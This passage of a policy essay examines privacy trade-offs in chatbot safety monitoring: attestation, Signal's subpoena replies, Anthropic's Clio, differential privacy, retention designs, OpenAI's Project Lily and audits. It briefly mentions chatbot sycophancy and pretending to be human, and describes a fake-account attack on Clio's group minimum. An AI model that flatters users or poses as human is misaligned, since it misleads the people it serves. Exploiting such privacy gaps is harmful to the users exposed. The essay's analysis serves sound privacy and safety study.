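1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. The chatbot and the classifier run there.
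2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it. This step is called attestation.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one. If they match, the phone encrypts the message so that only the protected area can open it.
4. The software decrypts the message, scores it, writes a reply, encrypts the reply for the phone and erases the text.

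If police demanded the conversation, the company could give them only encrypted data and details such as the time of the message. Apple uses a related design, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software sends a user's name to the police whenever a score exceeds 0.9, the phone will correctly confirm that it is connected to that software. Someone independent has to read the code to find out what it does. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from protected areas of processors. Many of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which the operator has.

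A classifier's result can reveal sensitive information even when the conversation text is hidden. According to Usercentrics, a privacy software company, OpenAI may run classifiers over business customers' data to produce metadata that doesn't contain the original text. Metadata consisting of an employee's account number and the words "self-harm, severe" would still reveal what an employer or insurer would most want to know.

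### What Signal could give investigators

The developer of Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, held very little user data when a prosecutor in Virginia subpoenaed it in the first half of 2016. The prosecutor demanded email addresses, history logs, browser cookie data and other information linked to two phone numbers. The developer could supply only the date when one of the numbers had registered and the date it was last used, Fortune (2016) reported from unsealed court documents.

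A later grand jury subpoena from California sought a user's name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and calls. Signal replied with the times when each account was created and last connected to the service. It gave the same kind of reply to another request, which came with a gag order. A grand jury in Washington, D.C., sought only those two times for each of 37 phone numbers. Signal took this as a sign that investigators increasingly know how little data it has.

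This safeguard held repeatedly against people with legal authority to demand data. Signal could comply fully with the Washington subpoena and disclose at most 74 timestamps, so it didn't have to persuade a judge that its users deserved privacy. Police could still read messages on a phone they had seized, or get them from the other person in the conversation.

But Signal achieves this partly by not looking for danger, so it can't detect that a user is suicidal or planning an attack. A chatbot company that used the same design would not have flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker, closed her account or debated calling the police.

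### Studying groups of users

A company may want to study its users' problems without identifying individual users. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations," to study conversations in groups. A language model first extracts the general content of each chat and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar chats and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model summarizes each remaining group. Finally, a model grades the summaries for privacy from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details), and the system removes groups whose summaries reveal private information.

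The minimum number of accounts prevents one man who wrote 500 times about his divorce from forming a group by himself. A minimum number of conversations is also needed because the summary might otherwise draw on too little material to hide anyone's details.

*Clio* is good evidence that a company can learn what people use its product for without reading individual chats. Analysts might learn from a summary that many users ask about insomnia after losing a job, but a detective couldn't use that summary to look up a particular user. In a test on 5,000 Claude conversations, very little of the material that reached analysts had low privacy scores (*Clio*, 2024).

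The same paper acknowledges that Clio's rich written summaries make formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply. One such guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect a result. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of conversations that differ only in one person's chats, and let *M* be the program that analyzes them. For every set of possible results *S*, the program must satisfy

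Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a person's chats can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. To meet this standard when it publishes how many users it flagged for self-harm, a company could add random noise that typically changes the number by 10 or 15. A national total of 40,000 would remain useful, while a village's total of 3 would become meaningless, which protects the people counted. There is no equally simple way to add noise to the text of a conversation.

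Without a formal guarantee, an attacker may find a way around the protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio. One conceivable weakness is the minimum group size. If the system required 50 accounts, somebody could open 49 and use them to write about the same rare disease as one real patient. The group would meet the minimum, and the patient would be protected only if the models left out her private details.

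Clio also doesn't replace the conversations it analyzes. Anthropic still holds them under its ordinary retention rules, so police can demand them instead of the summaries. Summaries can still be used to harm a whole group. The US Census Bureau's counts contained no names, but they helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. An advertiser that learned when lonely people use a chatbot could buy ads at those times without identifying anyone.

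### One detector built three ways

Any of three versions of the same detector could have monitored the 16-year-old who wrote that nobody would notice if she disappeared. The archive version keeps her full conversation and the flag for years. The 30-day version keeps only her account number, the date and a self-harm label. The on-device version changes the chatbot's reply on her phone and keeps nothing. The comparison assumes that the 30-day version stores no chat history elsewhere and that the chatbot also runs on the phone in the on-device version.

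| Who wants the record | Archive version | 30-day version | On-device version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police after two weeks | Conversation and flag | Account, date and label | Nothing from the company |
| Police after eight months | Conversation and flag | Nothing | Nothing from the company |
| Advertiser, with the company's help | Years of history for choosing ads | A list of people flagged that month | Nothing, unless software on the phone chooses the ad |
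| Litigant | Conversation, flag and any reviewer's notes | Label, if someone stops the deletion in time | Design documents and testimony |
| Reviewer handling an appeal | The original message | A label that nobody can check | Nothing to review |
| Auditor | Real cases to check for errors | Number of flags, but not their accuracy | Results from invented test conversations |
| Abuse investigator | Patterns over years and linked accounts | Repeated flags within a month | Nothing |

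The 30-day version gives up less privacy than the archive, but as with the scores that Anthropic may keep after deleting a chat, nobody could check whether the girl had only been quoting a song. A company that keeps only labels should therefore be wary of taking serious action based on them.

As long as the on-device version only offers help, a teenager who is shown a helpline number by mistake has nothing to appeal. Auditors could still test the software with thousands of invented conversations, including song lyrics and jokes, but real teenagers may express despair in ways that the testers didn't think of. Some users could agree to donate their conversations for testing, although volunteers may not resemble other users.

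The 30-day version would most hinder investigations into violence and organized abuse. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account almost eight months before the killings. Under the 30-day version, the company would have had no record of that decision to show the Canadian government, and the victims' families would have had much less evidence that staff had been warned. Detecting a banned user who returns also requires some record of the original account.

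A company could vary what it keeps according to the action it takes. It could keep nothing when the software only offers a helpline, but keep the relevant messages when it closes an account or calls the police, at least until the user has had time to appeal. This rule would save evidence mainly about people who had suffered a serious consequence. However, it would erase the warnings that the company wrongly dismissed, which are often the ones a grieving family wants to see.

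### Rules about who may use a flag

A company that does keep flags has to rely on rules about their use. Publishing the target categories tells users what the software looks for, but the categories have to be narrow. OpenAI lists threats, terrorism and weapons development among the uses it may prohibit, along with "illicit activity." That last phrase could cover buying cannabis or working without a visa, so the company could start searching for either without changing the published list.

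OpenAI's October 2026 announcement had a similar weakness. OpenAI said ChatGPT would respond more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs of violence but, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted, did not define those signs. Some secrecy may be justified, because an exact list would help attackers avoid detection. A company could still publish the categories in full and keep the trigger phrases private.

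It is harder to verify that safety data is kept separate from advertising. OpenAI allows authorized people to read user content for four reasons: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. Advertising isn't on the list, but the list covers access by people, and an advertising system could use a distress score without anyone opening the chat.

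Under a stronger separation, the advertising software could not query the safety database, and the system would log every attempt. The safety system could send the advertising software only an instruction not to show an ad, without giving a reason. If the company kept these instructions, they could still reveal something about a user, since someone who saw no ads for three weeks may have been in distress during that time.

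Referral criteria limit what reviewers may do with a flag. When staff disagree, they can refer to a written test instead of guessing what their manager would want. OpenAI's criteria restrain reviewers less than they could because the company has made them flexible and outsiders see none of the individual decisions. A second reviewer from another team could check each proposed referral, though an emergency may not leave time for this.

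### Project Lily and the limits of reviewer controls

OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, limits access to people who need it and requires them to take privacy training. It has described a stricter rule for child sexual abuse, under which human experts review content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, and only the responsible teams can see the information. Reports in September 2026 about a different group of readers gave some evidence of how well such controls work.

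Cox revealed on the news site 404 Media that contractors on what OpenAI called Project Lily were reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the chatbot's replies. The aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to pretend to be human. The project operated separately from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). OpenAI's admissions cover only part of what has been said about it:

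| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People may read chats to improve models unless the user opts out | OpenAI's stated policy |
| Sensitive details can reach the contractors despite filtering | OpenAI's acknowledgment to 404 Media |
| Hundreds of contractors read the chats, sometimes whole conversations | Reporting from leaked documents and real prompts |
| Contractors can see a summary of the user's past chats | Press reports |
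| OpenAI misled users, and "strangers" reviewed millions of chats without consent | Allegation in a proposed class action |

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. In its description of the program, OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). This is more serious because the summary of past chats sometimes indicates where a person may live.

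Small error rates add up across a conversation. If a filter catches 99% of identifying details and a chat contains ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%,

assuming the errors are independent. A filter that good would still leave something identifying in about one such chat in ten. Removing names also leaves the subject intact, so a contractor who was checking for excessive emojis could find themselves reading about a stranger's plan to die.

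The problem with OpenAI's access rule is that it allowed more than many users seem to have realized. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. The reports don't show that OpenAI broke the rule, since improving models is one of the four reasons for access it permits. They also don't show that anybody passed safety flags to the contractors, or that a contractor misused a chat.

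404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a company must tell people before it shares their data, and that this duty depends on what the company knows, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone. Under that ruling, removing usernames would not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the contractors. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, but only for users who switched the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

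If the class action that Law360 reported proceeds, discovery could reveal the access logs, which would show who opened which conversations and for what stated reason. Logs stop misuse only if somebody checks them, but they can at least let people argue about misuse from evidence rather than trust.

### Transparency reports, audits and appeals

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which could provide such evidence. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised that the reports will include anonymized examples, policy changes and relevant data. But OpenAI will decide which findings are "meaningful," and Rijo pointed out that it has not committed to particular figures, such as the number of accounts it bans or the error rate of its age prediction.

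Referral figures would be more useful for detecting function creep if a company separated them by target category, by the kind of agency that received them and by what happened afterward. A total would reveal little, because it could stay the same even if drug cases replaced threats to kill. The company could also publish how often other departments asked for safety data and how often the safety team refused. A refusal would be good evidence that an internal safeguard worked, but no chatbot company is known to have published one.

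Signal sets a useful example by working to unseal the requests it receives from investigators and publishing them with its replies, so readers can compare what investigators wanted with what they got. A chatbot company couldn't do this with most referrals without exposing the user, but it could publish redacted examples of unusual demands.

Outside auditors could check what a company chooses to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, with access that journalists and academics rarely have, and follow rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

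An assessment of whether a model behaves safely might not uncover reuse of self-harm flags. To find it, auditors would have to examine database permissions and logs of queries from other departments. They could also create test accounts, get the safety system to flag them, and check whether the flags turned up in training data or affected the ads shown to those accounts. Lurie and colleagues could only observe ads from outside, but auditors with access to the company's systems could trace the reason for any difference in the ads.

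Notice lets affected users do some of the checking themselves. OpenAI says it "may" notify users when it takes action against them, giving details and reasons, and that they can appeal. Users will generally know if they have lost an account, but they are much less likely to know that a reviewer read their chats and dismissed the flag, or that the company told the police about them. Immediate notice could disrupt an investigation, so a company might delay it for a fixed period. A court can also forbid notice, as happened with one of the requests to Signal.

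### Changing the policy or the design

A weakness of all these internal rules is that the company that wrote them can change them and apply the new version to data it already has. ConductAtlas recorded that in May 2026 OpenAI revised its privacy policy to let it share limited information with a new kind of recipient, selected marketing partners, subject to users' choices. There is no sign that this includes safety flags, and OpenAI still says it doesn't share chat content for advertising.

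A policy limiting reuse is still worth having. A company that breaks a public promise can be fined, as Twitter was, and employees can cite the promise when a manager asks for something improper. The policy works less well when the company announces a change to it in advance and most users don't read the announcement.

A design that keeps nothing makes the same change slower and more expensive. Suppose two companies decide on the same day to use self-harm flags for advertising. The one that has kept 125 million flags can begin that afternoon, while the one that discards its scores has to write new software, test it and wait for users to say something revealing. It can't recover what people wrote before the change. Engineers may object or talk to reporters during the delay, and users have time to leave.

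But software updates can also undo a design's limits on reuse. An app that classifies messages on the phone could start reporting the results after an update, and most people install updates without reviewing them. Confidential computing has the same weakness if one company writes both the server's program and the app that verifies it, because the company could change both at once.

Governments may also demand such a change. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI withdrew its request the next month after finding another way to open the phone. No higher court decided whether the government could force a company to weaken its product.

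If a company publishes its source code, and anyone can build from it exactly the same app that users receive, researchers can check each update for harmful changes. A public log of every release makes it harder to send an altered version to a single suspect, much as Apple's single worldwide list would have exposed a secret addition for one country. These measures give people a chance to object before too much data has leaked, provided that somebody checks and that users can refuse the update without losing the app.
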